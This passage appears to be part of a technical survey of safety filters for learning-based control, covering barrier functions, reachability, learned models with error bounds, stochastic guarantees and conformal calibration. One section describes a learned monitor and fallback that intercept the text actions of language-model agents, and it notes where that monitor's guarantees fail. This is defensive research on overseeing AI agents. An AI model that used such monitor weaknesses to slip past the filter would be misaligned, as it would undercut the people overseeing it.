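Here α is a constant that sets how fast h may fall. The first term is negative when the proposal violates the barrier inequality, and its size is proportional to the violation. The sum of the other terms falls as the proposal moves away from the filter's correction, but never below −1. Both penalties depend on the velocity the policy proposed, even though the robot carried out the corrected one.

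They trained policies with the filter, with the additional reward, with both and with neither, using 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random environments. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and additional reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
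| Additional reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy that had never had one, probably because the filter had prevented the collisions it would have learned from. The task reward penalized hitting an obstacle, but a policy under a working filter almost never incurs that penalty. Many different proposals also led to the same corrected velocity, and so to the same task reward, so training did little to favor the safe ones.

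Most of the improvement in tests without a filter comes from the additional reward. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent is too small to matter in 1,000 tests. When both training and testing included random errors in the robot's velocity, the policy trained with the filter and the reward scored 91.7 per cent without the filter, while the policy trained with only the reward scored 87.6. This is better evidence that training with the filter helps, though it comes from one simple task.

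Yang and colleagues also prove that a continuous-time barrier filter remains nearly valid in a simulator with time steps of length T:

h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − αT)ᵏ h(x₀) − μ(T)/(αT).

μ(T) is the largest error from treating h as linear during one step, and μ(T)/T goes to zero as T does. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and has to stay in a disc of radius 1 metre, with h = 1 − |x|², α = 1 and T = 0.01 seconds. Then μ is 0.0001 and the last term is 0.01, so the robot can leave the disc by at most about 5 millimetres. The proof assumes that the robot follows velocity commands exactly and stays in some bounded region.

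They then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and ran it without a filter, partly because noisy state estimates make a filter hard to use on the real machine. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its foot and stumbled under a policy trained without the barrier terms. These results demonstrate what the policy can do, but none of the invariance proof applies to the robot without the filter, because nothing checks the network's output against the barrier inequality.

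### When filtering costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that using a perfect filter during training does not limit how good the final policy can be, although many researchers had assumed that any filter must. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that, from state x, are certain to keep the next state in the largest safe set. A filter is perfect if it always returns an input from A(x) and leaves every proposed input in A(x) unchanged. Hsu and colleagues had already stated the corresponding result for control problems, and the newer theorem extends it to reinforcement learning.

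The proof compares two problems. In one, the policy may choose only inputs from A(x). In the other, it may propose any input and the filter corrects it, which makes the filter part of the environment. The best achievable value in the filtered problem satisfies

V(x) = max over u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the state that follows the corrected input. As u runs through all inputs, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the inputs in A(x). The maximum is therefore the same as in the first problem. Both problems have the same equation, and because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution. A policy that comes within ε of the best value in the filtered problem then also comes within ε of the best safe policy, provided that it still runs through the same filter.

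For example, suppose three inputs in some state lead to total rewards of 5, 3 and 2, and only the first is unsafe. If the filter replaces the first with the third, the three proposals earn the policy 2, 3 and 2, so the best is still 3. The best is also 3 if the filter substitutes the second input instead. But if an overcautious filter also blocks the second input, the policy can get only 2. The same proof then shows that the policy can become the best among those that use only the inputs the filter allows.

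The theorem has several conditions:

- Every training run starts in the largest safe set, which must not be empty.
- The dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays in place after training.
- The learning algorithm converges on ordinary Markov decision processes, and whatever its convergence proof assumes, such as sufficient exploration, also holds under the filter.

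The first condition excludes some common noise models, such as normally distributed gusts, for which the largest safe set may be empty. The third condition excludes most real robots because, as Hsu and colleagues note, computing a perfect filter for them is infeasible. The fourth holds for some algorithms that store a separate value for every state and input, but convergence proofs of this kind rarely cover large neural networks. The result also covers only eventual performance, not how long training takes.

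The safe learning problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a budget of zero, and the usual multiplier methods lose their guarantee when the budget is zero. A safety filter avoids this problem because the filtered problem has no budget to enforce, but the designer needs the safe set before the task policy starts to learn.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall in the other. They first trained a fallback policy and a safety value V with the discounted reachability method. One filter used only the learned V. The other simulated the proposed input followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the input only if the robot would stop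 safely.

With five random seeds per task, the simulating filter had no violations while the task policy trained. The filter based on V had some, but fewer than the budget-based CPO or an ordinary algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the final rewards of these two baselines. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter also learned fastest and earned the highest reward. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that high speed brings the robot close to the wall, so without a filter it wastes many runs on crashes.

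The count of zero violations excludes the preparation of the filter. Training the safety policy took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task policies, and no filter prevented crashes during that stage. Crashes do no harm in a simulator, but the method would not make learning from scratch safe on a physical robot.

The two filters also preserve different parts of the proof. In the simulating filter, the network only provides a way to brake, and the simulation checks whether it works. A badly trained fallback therefore makes the filter cautious but not unsafe, as long as the simulator matches the machine. In this benchmark the match is exact, because the machine is itself a simulation. The filter based on V has no such check, so overestimating the value of a single state can let a fatal input through.

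### Safety from camera images

All these filters need a formula for the constraint set. For a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, the constraint is not to spill any. The state would have to include the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag, and the dynamics would have to describe how they move. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces these formulas with neural networks.

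The method starts with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts how z changes after each input. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier learns a margin l(z) that is negative for failures. Reinforcement learning then computes V from this margin using the discounted safety Bellman equation. This training uses the world model's predictions, so it requires no further spills by the real robot. During operation, the filter predicts the next latent state and switches to the fallback if V at that state is at or below a small positive threshold.

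The first test used a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle. The network received images and the car's heading but not its position. The world model was trained on 2,000 recordings of random driving. Compared with a numerical solution on a grid, the learned V marked 0.3 per cent of all states as safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1 per cent as unsafe when they were safe. About 22 per cent of states were unsafe, so the filter missed roughly one unsafe state in 70. The learned fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller could do so. A similar network that received the true state succeeded from 246.

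The recordings limit which states the filter can classify as safe. When Nakamura and colleagues left out all right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error made the filter too cautious, but missing data can also hide a danger. A world model trained without any spills cannot predict one, so the training data must include failures.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a method from the expected-cost tradition that estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks inputs above a chosen limit. Both used the same world model and failure classifier, and each ran 50 times:

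| Filter | Safe success | Violation | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter risk limit led to 11 violations and latent reachability to 10, but unlike the stricter limit, the reachability filter still let the arm complete its task. The training signal may explain this difference. SQRL learns from a cost that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, while reachability learns from a margin, which can also distinguish near misses from comfortable distances. Hsu and colleagues describe this as a general advantage of reachability over binary costs.

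For the real bag of sweets, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the arm lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spills. The researchers filtered a policy that had learned a bad way of gripping the bag. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a different background, but it failed to prevent a spill with two kinds of sweets in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move.

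Nakamura and colleagues' method applies the logic of the invariance proof to the world model. If V were exact and the model's predictions were certain, there would always be an input that keeps a latent state with V ≥ 0 in the safe set. For this guarantee to hold for the real bag, the designer would have to prove that the latent state contains everything relevant, the predictions are accurate, the classifier recognises every failure and the learned V is correct. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, their implementation has no formal assurance.

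Another part of the proof fails when the world model's predictions are random, because the method then uses the expected value of V in the next state. If an input leads to V = 1 with probability 0.9 and V = −1 with probability 0.1, the expected value is 0.8 and the filter accepts the input, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A worst-case filter would reject it. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled predictions as a more cautious alternative, but a finite sample can still miss a rare outcome.

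### Language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to agents built on large language models. The input u is the text the agent produces, such as a purchase order or a driving command. The latent state summarizes recent observations and actions. The margin measures consequences in the world, for example how far a customer's bank balance is above a required minimum.

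Suppose the balance is 900 dollars, the minimum is 500, and an automatic payment of 300 is due tomorrow. If the agent places a 200 dollar order today, the balance falls to 700, which is allowed, but tomorrow it will be 400. Checking only the current balance would miss this danger, just as checking only the car's position misses its speed. Most existing safeguards for language models only detect and block bad outputs. Once the agent has placed the order, blocking its next message does not help, but cancelling the order might. Likewise, an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act.

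Pandya and colleagues therefore use the discounted safety equation to train a fallback together with the monitor. The filter switches to the fallback when a proposed text fails the test. It does not need access to the agent's weights, so one filter can protect different agents. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, they report that the filter detected danger more accurately than safeguards trained on the text alone, without reducing task performance.

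The filter in this setting still has a fallback, a monitor and an intervention, but it loses the safety guarantee. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues requires the monitor to be right about every possible next state whenever it lets an input through. Here the monitor is a learned estimate, and nobody has a bound on how a website, a seller or another driver may respond. Pandya and colleagues also simplify the problem by treating the latent state as if it identified one state of the world. A robust version would have to be safe in every state that fits the agent's observations. In the driver-assistance task, the filter can change only the advice, so even a perfect fallback protects the car only if the driver follows that advice.

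## Guarantees when the model or the certificate is learned

A safety proof can accommodate a learned component if the designer can bound that component's error. Nobody has such a bound for the websites and sellers that a shopping agent deals with, but cars and drones obey mostly familiar physics. Engineers usually begin by splitting the dynamics:

xₖ₊₁ = f_known(xₖ, uₖ) + f_learned(xₖ, uₖ) + eₖ.

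The known part comes from physics. A learning algorithm fits the learned part to effects in recorded data that the physics doesn't explain, such as brakes fading at high speed. The error eₖ is everything that remains, including gusts. Schoellig and colleagues set the known part to zero if the engineer knows nothing about the machine.

Robust guarantees require the true error to always lie in the uncertainty set E(xₖ, uₖ). This set can be small near the recorded data and large elsewhere. The proofs do not depend on how the learned part was obtained, so it can be a linear function or a neural network.

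### A barrier condition with an error bound

In continuous time, let f̂ be the sum of the known and learned parts, so that ẋ = f̂(x, u) + e, and suppose that |e| ≤ ε(x). The barrier function then changes at the rate ∇h·f̂ + ∇h·e. In the worst case the error points directly against the gradient and lowers this rate by |∇h|ε. The robust barrier condition subtracts that amount in advance:

∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) − |∇h(x)| ε(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

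An input that satisfies this condition satisfies the ordinary barrier inequality for every error within the bound, so the deterministic theorem applies to the real machine.

For the braking car with |u| ≤ 1, suppose the model predicts the acceleration to within 0.2. The old barrier h = p − v²/2 is no longer valid, because on its boundary full braking only just keeps h constant with an exact model, which leaves no input to correct an error. The designer has to rebuild it for the weakest deceleration that full braking might produce, 0.8, which gives h = p − v²/1.6, as in the reachability section. At p = 3 and v = −2, with α(h) = h, the filter then requires u ≥ 0.8. With an exact model and the old barrier, it would require only u ≥ 0.5. If more data reduce the error bound to 0.05, the shortest safe distance at this speed falls from 2.5 metres to about 2.1.

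If the bound is wrong, the guarantee fails as it did on the slippery road in the first section. If the true error is −0.4, a car at p = 2.5 and v = −2, on the edge of the supposedly safe set, needs 3.3 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1 metre per second. Cosner (2025) warns in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* that violated assumptions can lead to "false confidence and catastrophic safety failures".

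Some machines stay close to the safe set even when the error bound is slightly too small. Suppose the filter can also satisfy the robust condition outside the safe set, with α(h) = γh, and the true error lowers ḣ by up to η more than the designer allowed for. Then ḣ ≥ −γh − η, so h never falls below −η/γ if the machine starts in the safe set. If a velocity-controlled robot's error exceeds its bound by 0.1 metres per second and γ is 1 per second, the robot strays at most 10 centimetres past the line. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. The braking car lacks it because it already brakes as hard as it can at the edge of its safe set.

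### A tube from data

Model predictive control can absorb the error of a learned model in the tube around its plan. For linear systems, Schoellig and colleagues describe how an engineer fits matrices Â and B̂ to recorded states and inputs by least squares. If the true matrices differ from these by Δ_A and Δ_B, the machine follows

xₖ₊₁ = Âxₖ + B̂uₖ + w̃ₖ, with w̃ₖ = Δ_A xₖ + Δ_B uₖ + wₖ.

The constraints limit x and u, so bounds on Δ_A and Δ_B also bound w̃. The tube construction from the section on model predictive control therefore applies unchanged.

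The corridor robot in that section had to stay within 1 metre of the centre line, with inputs up to 0.5 and disturbances up to 0.1. Suppose the engineer has estimated from data how strongly the robot responds to its input, with an error of at most 10 per cent. That error adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the disturbance bound. With the same feedback, the tube's half-width grows from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, so the plan must stay within 0.7 metres of the centre line. If further measurements reduce the error to 2 per cent, the plan may go up to 0.78 metres from it.

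If a steady push of 0.2 acts on the robot instead of the assumed maximum of 0.15, the deviation from the plan grows towards 0.4. If the plan stays at 0.7, the robot is at 1.05 after three steps and has hit the wall. The planning problem then has no solution, because no permitted plan starts close enough to the robot's position.

### Where the bounds come from

Bounds can come from Lipschitz continuity. Suppose a test shows that the car's brakes fall short of the model by 0.05 at 2 metres per second, and the engineer assumes that this shortfall changes by at most 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The shortfall is then at most 0.15 at 3 metres per second and at most 0.25 at 4. Two measurements that differ by more than the assumed constant allows would refute it, but measurements cannot confirm it, because the shortfall may change faster between the measured speeds.

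If a neural network serves as the model, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' norms, provided its activation functions never amplify differences. For three layers with norm 2 each, the bound is 8. Schoellig and colleagues describe training methods that keep these norms small. However, the model error is the difference between the real machine and the network, so bounding the error's Lipschitz constant this way also requires the machine's constant, which must still be assumed.

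Gaussian processes provide confidence bands instead. The engineer treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution in which values at nearby points are similar. A formula called the kernel, κ(z, z′), states how strongly the values at z and z′ correlate, where z combines state and input. Given measured values y, the prediction at a new point z is normally distributed with

mean = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

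variance = κ(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(z) contains those between the measured points and z, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The band is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Algorithms for safe exploration use such bands to decide which inputs are safe enough to try.

The measured values y do not appear in the formula for the variance, so the width of the band depends heavily on the kernel. Suppose the kernel is exp(−|z − z′|²/2ℓ²) and there is a single noise-free measurement, one unit away from z. The standard deviation at z is 0.80 with a length scale ℓ of 1, and 0.20 with ℓ = 5. The second band is a quarter as wide because the engineer assumed a smoother function. Engineers often choose ℓ by how well it fits the data, but the data may not show how the function behaves in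 a gap between measurements.

Schoellig and colleagues show this with a car that learns the shape of hilly ground from noisy measurements with a gap. A model built from waves of the correct period predicted the ground accurately even across the gap. A Gaussian process with well-chosen parameters had a wider uncertainty band there, but the band was reliable. With the wrong waves or the wrong kernel parameters, the predictions were biased and the uncertainty bands were too narrow.

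They then used the learned ground model in a planner with a speed limit of 0.6, enforced as |v| + βσᵥ ≤ 0.6, where σᵥ is the predicted standard deviation of the speed. With β = 0 the car broke the limit. Raising β to 2 reduced the violations but increased the task cost. More measurements in the gap then lowered the cost, and the car kept to the limit. The planner also had to approximate the predictions for later steps, because a Gaussian process predicts only one step ahead. Common methods for predicting several steps linearise the dynamics or ignore the correlation between successive errors, so a valid one-step band does not guarantee a valid band for the whole plan.

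An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions is used to estimate their error. This works only if the networks disagree wherever they are wrong, but networks trained only on dry roads may all predict dry-road braking on a wet one. Schoellig and colleagues call obtaining reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks a non-trivial problem.

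### Valid everywhere or point by point

A confidence band can be valid in two senses, and the invariance proof needs the stronger one. A uniform band satisfies

P( |e(z)| ≤ ε(z) for every z ) ≥ 1 − δ,

while a pointwise band satisfies only

P( |e(z)| ≤ ε(z) ) ≥ 1 − δ for each z separately.

The probability is over the random noise in the data. Suppose a car can choose among 50 steering angles, all of them unsafe, and a pointwise band wrongly admits each with probability 1 per cent. If these errors are independent, the band admits at least one angle with a probability of about 40 per cent, and the filter will then use an unsafe angle. Because the filter picks inputs that the model predicts are safe, it tends to select those whose safety the model overestimates.

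Uniform bands, which must hold at many states at once, are wider than bands for a single state. For a normally distributed prediction at one point, 1.96 standard deviations on either side give 95 per cent confidence. Keeping that confidence across 1,000 points at once requires about 4.06 standard deviations if the 5 per cent failure probability is split equally among them. Covering the states between those points requires a further assumption, such as a known Lipschitz constant.

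With a uniform band and δ = 0.05, the invariance theorem holds for all time with 95 per cent confidence. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the recorded data were misleading, in which case every car that uses the model has the same faulty bound. It is therefore different from a 5 per cent chance of failure on each drive.

Schoellig and colleagues summarise in a table what each family of methods assumes and can guarantee. A selection, in simplified form:

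| Method | Prior knowledge | Description of the error | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | linear dynamics or known basis functions | bounds on the coefficients | robust stability; robust or probabilistic constraint satisfaction |
| Neural network model | architecture; sometimes physical structure or a Lipschitz constant | bounds derived from that structure | stability |
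| Gaussian process | kernel, prior mean, noise model | confidence bands | probabilistic constraint satisfaction; worst-case safety within the bands |
| Planning directly from recorded trajectories | sufficiently long horizon, suitable tuning | bounds that depend on the noise | stability; constraint satisfaction |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned model | reward, states and actions; optional structure | for example, the spread of an ensemble | safety through barriers, Lyapunov functions or filters; soft budgets |
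| Reinforcement learning without a model | reward, states and actions | none | "none intrinsic" |

A safety filter can protect a policy learned without a model, but the filter needs a model or a certificate, so it brings back the assumptions that model-free learning avoided.

### Noise without a bound

Many learned models describe the noise as Gaussian. A Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so no bounded set is forward invariant. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example

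xₖ₊₁ = uₖ + wₖ,

where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the state must stay between −1 and 1. The best input is always 0, yet the state leaves the interval with a probability of about 32 per cent at each step. After ten steps, the chance that it has stayed inside throughout is about 2 per cent. Less noise only delays the exit. With additive Gaussian noise and a bounded set, the probability of leaving at each step is always above some positive number, so the state eventually leaves with probability one.

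*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore replaces invariance with the requirement that the state stay in the set for a finite number of steps with a prescribed probability. A barrier function can certify this if its condition holds on average. Suppose that h never exceeds a number M and that the policy ensures

E[h(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ] ≥ a h(xₖ), with 0 < a < 1.

If the machine starts in the safe set, the probability that it leaves within K steps is then at most

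1 − (h(x₀)/M) aᴷ.

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, prove a more general version based on work by Harold Kushner. The proof uses a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never above its present one. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale W ever exceeds a level λ with probability at most W₀/λ. It extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to a whole run. Here the process is

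Wₖ = M − aᴷ⁻ᵏ h(xₖ), for k = 0, …, K.

Wₖ is never negative, because h is at most M and a is below 1. Its expected next value is M − aᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ E[h(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ], which is at most Wₖ by the barrier condition. If the machine leaves the safe set, h is negative and W exceeds M. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most W₀/M, which is the bound above.

For a = 0.999, h(x₀)/M = 0.9 and K = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.905, or about 0.19. At ten steps per second, this covers ten seconds. For K = 1,000, the bound rises to 0.67. The result is similar to an expected-cost budget. If the first exit has cost 1 and later exits have cost 0, then by the theorem the expected undiscounted cost over 100 steps is at most 0.19. But the proof requires knowing the noise well enough to bound the expected value of h in every state, whereas a CMDP algorithm estimates the expected cost from runs.

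The bound can also be extremely loose. If the noise in the example above is reduced to a standard deviation of 0.1 and the input stays at 0, the state leaves the interval less than once in 10²² steps. With h = 1 − x² and M = 1, the expected next value of h is 0.99, so a can be at most 0.99. Starting from the centre, the bound on the probability of leaving within 100 steps is then 63 per cent. The bound is this loose because the theorem uses only the mean of h, so it gives the same result for frequent small losses as for rare large ones with the same mean.

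The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues uses more information about the noise. If h never falls more than b below its expected value in one step, and its variance at each step is at most σ², Freedman's inequality limits the exit probability to

(s/(λ + s))^(λ+s) exp(λ), with λ = aᴷh(x₀)/b and s = Kσ²/b².

Take a = 0.999 and K = 100 again, with M = 10, h(x₀) = 9 and b = 1. For σ = 0.2, Freedman's version bounds the failure probability at about 0.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the simpler bound. For σ = 0.5 it gives 30 per cent, so the simpler bound is better. Freedman's version doesn't need the upper limit M, which helps when h is a distance. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that bounds requiring a bounded function exclude non-constant polynomials when the safe set is unbounded. But the limit b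 rules out Gaussian noise in the example above, where a single gust can lower h by any amount.

If h is concave, a filter that checks h only at the average next state overestimates safety, because the average of h over the noise is lower (Jensen's inequality). With h = 1 − x², the difference is exactly the variance of the noise. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) includes a correction for this kind of error in linear systems whose state the controller has to estimate. Estimation adds the risk that the true h is negative while the estimate looks safe. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) bounds this risk separately from the risk that the estimate itself falls too low.

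Model error can violate the assumptions a theorem makes about random noise. In one simulation in the 2023 paper, a four-legged robot walks along a narrow path, and the noise represents the difference between a simplified model and the full one. The theorem assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent, but an unexpected load on one side of the robot causes an error in the same direction at every step. A condition that holds on average over all loads may therefore fail throughout a run with one particular load.

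### Neural certificates

An engineer who has a good model may still be unable to find a valid barrier by hand. A neural certificate is a neural network that represents h. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train one by minimising a loss with three parts. Without their weights, and with one margin m for all three, it is

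Σ max(0, m − h(x)) over sampled safe states

\+ Σ max(0, m + h(x)) over sampled unsafe states

\+ Σ max(0, m − ∇h(x)·f(x, u) − γh(x)) over sampled safe pairs of state and input.

The three parts of the loss penalise a low h in safe states, a high h in unsafe states, and violations of the barrier inequality. If the loss is zero, none of these occurs at the samples. But the invariance theorem requires the barrier inequality to hold at every state in the safe set, and the network may violate it between samples.

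The margin m can close these gaps if the engineer knows how quickly the conditions can change. Suppose the left side of the inequality changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 at each sample. The inequality then holds within 0.1 of every sample. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and distance means the largest difference in any variable, ten samples per variable are enough. That makes a million samples for six variables and 10¹² for twelve.

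The labels are another source of error, because labelling states correctly requires knowing the safe set, not only the constraints. Yang and Sibai infer the labels from expert demonstrations. They know the controller that the experts would follow if safety were no concern, and label as unsafe the states that this controller visits but the experts avoid.

In simulation, they compared the resulting filter with two earlier methods that learn barriers from demonstrations, iDBF and ROCBF. On a pendulum with two state variables, their filter failed in 0.2 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 and 5.0 per cent for the earlier methods. A drone with six state variables crashed in 17.1 per cent of runs with their filter, compared with 65.7 and 75.0 per cent with the earlier methods. With a barrier trained on labels from the function that had guided the experts, the drone crashed in only 1.5 per cent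 of runs. Wrong labels therefore probably caused most of the drone's crashes with their filter, but the barrier trained on better labels was still not a valid certificate.

### Verifying the network or avoiding the need

Formal verification can prove that a trained network satisfies the barrier conditions everywhere in a region. One method divides the region into boxes and computes a lower bound on the relevant expression in each. Consider the small network

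y = 0.4 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2), for x between 0 and 1.

If the verifier bounds each term separately, the lower bound is 0.4 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.4, which doesn't prove that y is positive. If it splits the range at 0.5, the lower bound is 0.1 in both halves, so y is always positive. A network with many state variables may need splits along each one, and the number of boxes then grows as fast as the number of cells in a reachability grid. The result also holds only for the dynamics in the verifier's model. Schoellig and colleagues list software for this kind of verification, including FOSSIL, which trains neural barriers and then verifies them.

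In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) build the barrier from a simulated fallback policy, as described in the section on control barrier functions, but use a neural network as the fallback. The network learns to bring the machine quickly into a small set around a resting state, where a simple linear controller provably keeps it. The authors don't need to verify the network, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated path satisfies the constraints and ends in this set. A badly trained network therefore makes the safe set smaller but not invalid. The task policy then learns with a filter based on this barrier as its last layer. Yun and colleagues report no violations for a simulated drone with ten state variables and better performance than all the baselines they tested. Their proof assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics. With a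 learned model, the simulated path could differ from the real one, so the designer would again need an error bound.

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, improve the training data instead. Most random states are clearly safe or clearly bound to end in a violation, but a filter has to be accurate on the boundary between the two. They use the maximum principle, a theorem from optimal control, to compute trajectories that only just avoid a violation, and train a reachability network on states along them. Their filter for a racing car with eight state variables runs in about 3 milliseconds. They report faster learning and fewer failures than with uniformly sampled states, but better samples do not bound the network's remaining error.

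### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction turns the measured errors of any predictor into a bound, without a kernel or a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network predicts safety margins. An engineer sets aside 99 test cases and records how much the network overestimated the margin in each. If q is the 95th smallest of these errors, then in a new case the network overestimates the margin by at most q with probability at least 95 per cent.

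The proof is by counting. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with a probability of at least 95 per cent. That probability is an average over all cases, so the bound could fail every time the road is wet, as long as wet roads make up no more than 5 per cent of cases.

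Successive states in one drive are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. An engineer can treat each drive as one case and record its largest error, which works if the drives are independent and use the same policy. But a filter that uses q changes the policy, and the car may then visit states that were rare in the test drives.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the bound during operation. Their filter aims for an error rate δ. After each step it updates its working rate by

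δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + λ(δ − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 otherwise. A failure lowers δₜ, which raises q and makes the filter more cautious. Over T steps, the share of failed bounds differs from δ by at most (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + λ)/(Tλ), with no assumption of exchangeability. For δ = δ₁ = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the share lies between about 8 and 12 per cent.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits how often the bound fails, but a single failure can put a car in a state from which it can no longer stop. The filter also measures its errors against the learned safety value of the next state, because it cannot observe the true value. If the network overestimates safety by a similar amount in both states, the filter may not detect the error. In simulated driving tasks with camera images, the adaptive filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold,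 especially in conditions that differed from the training data.
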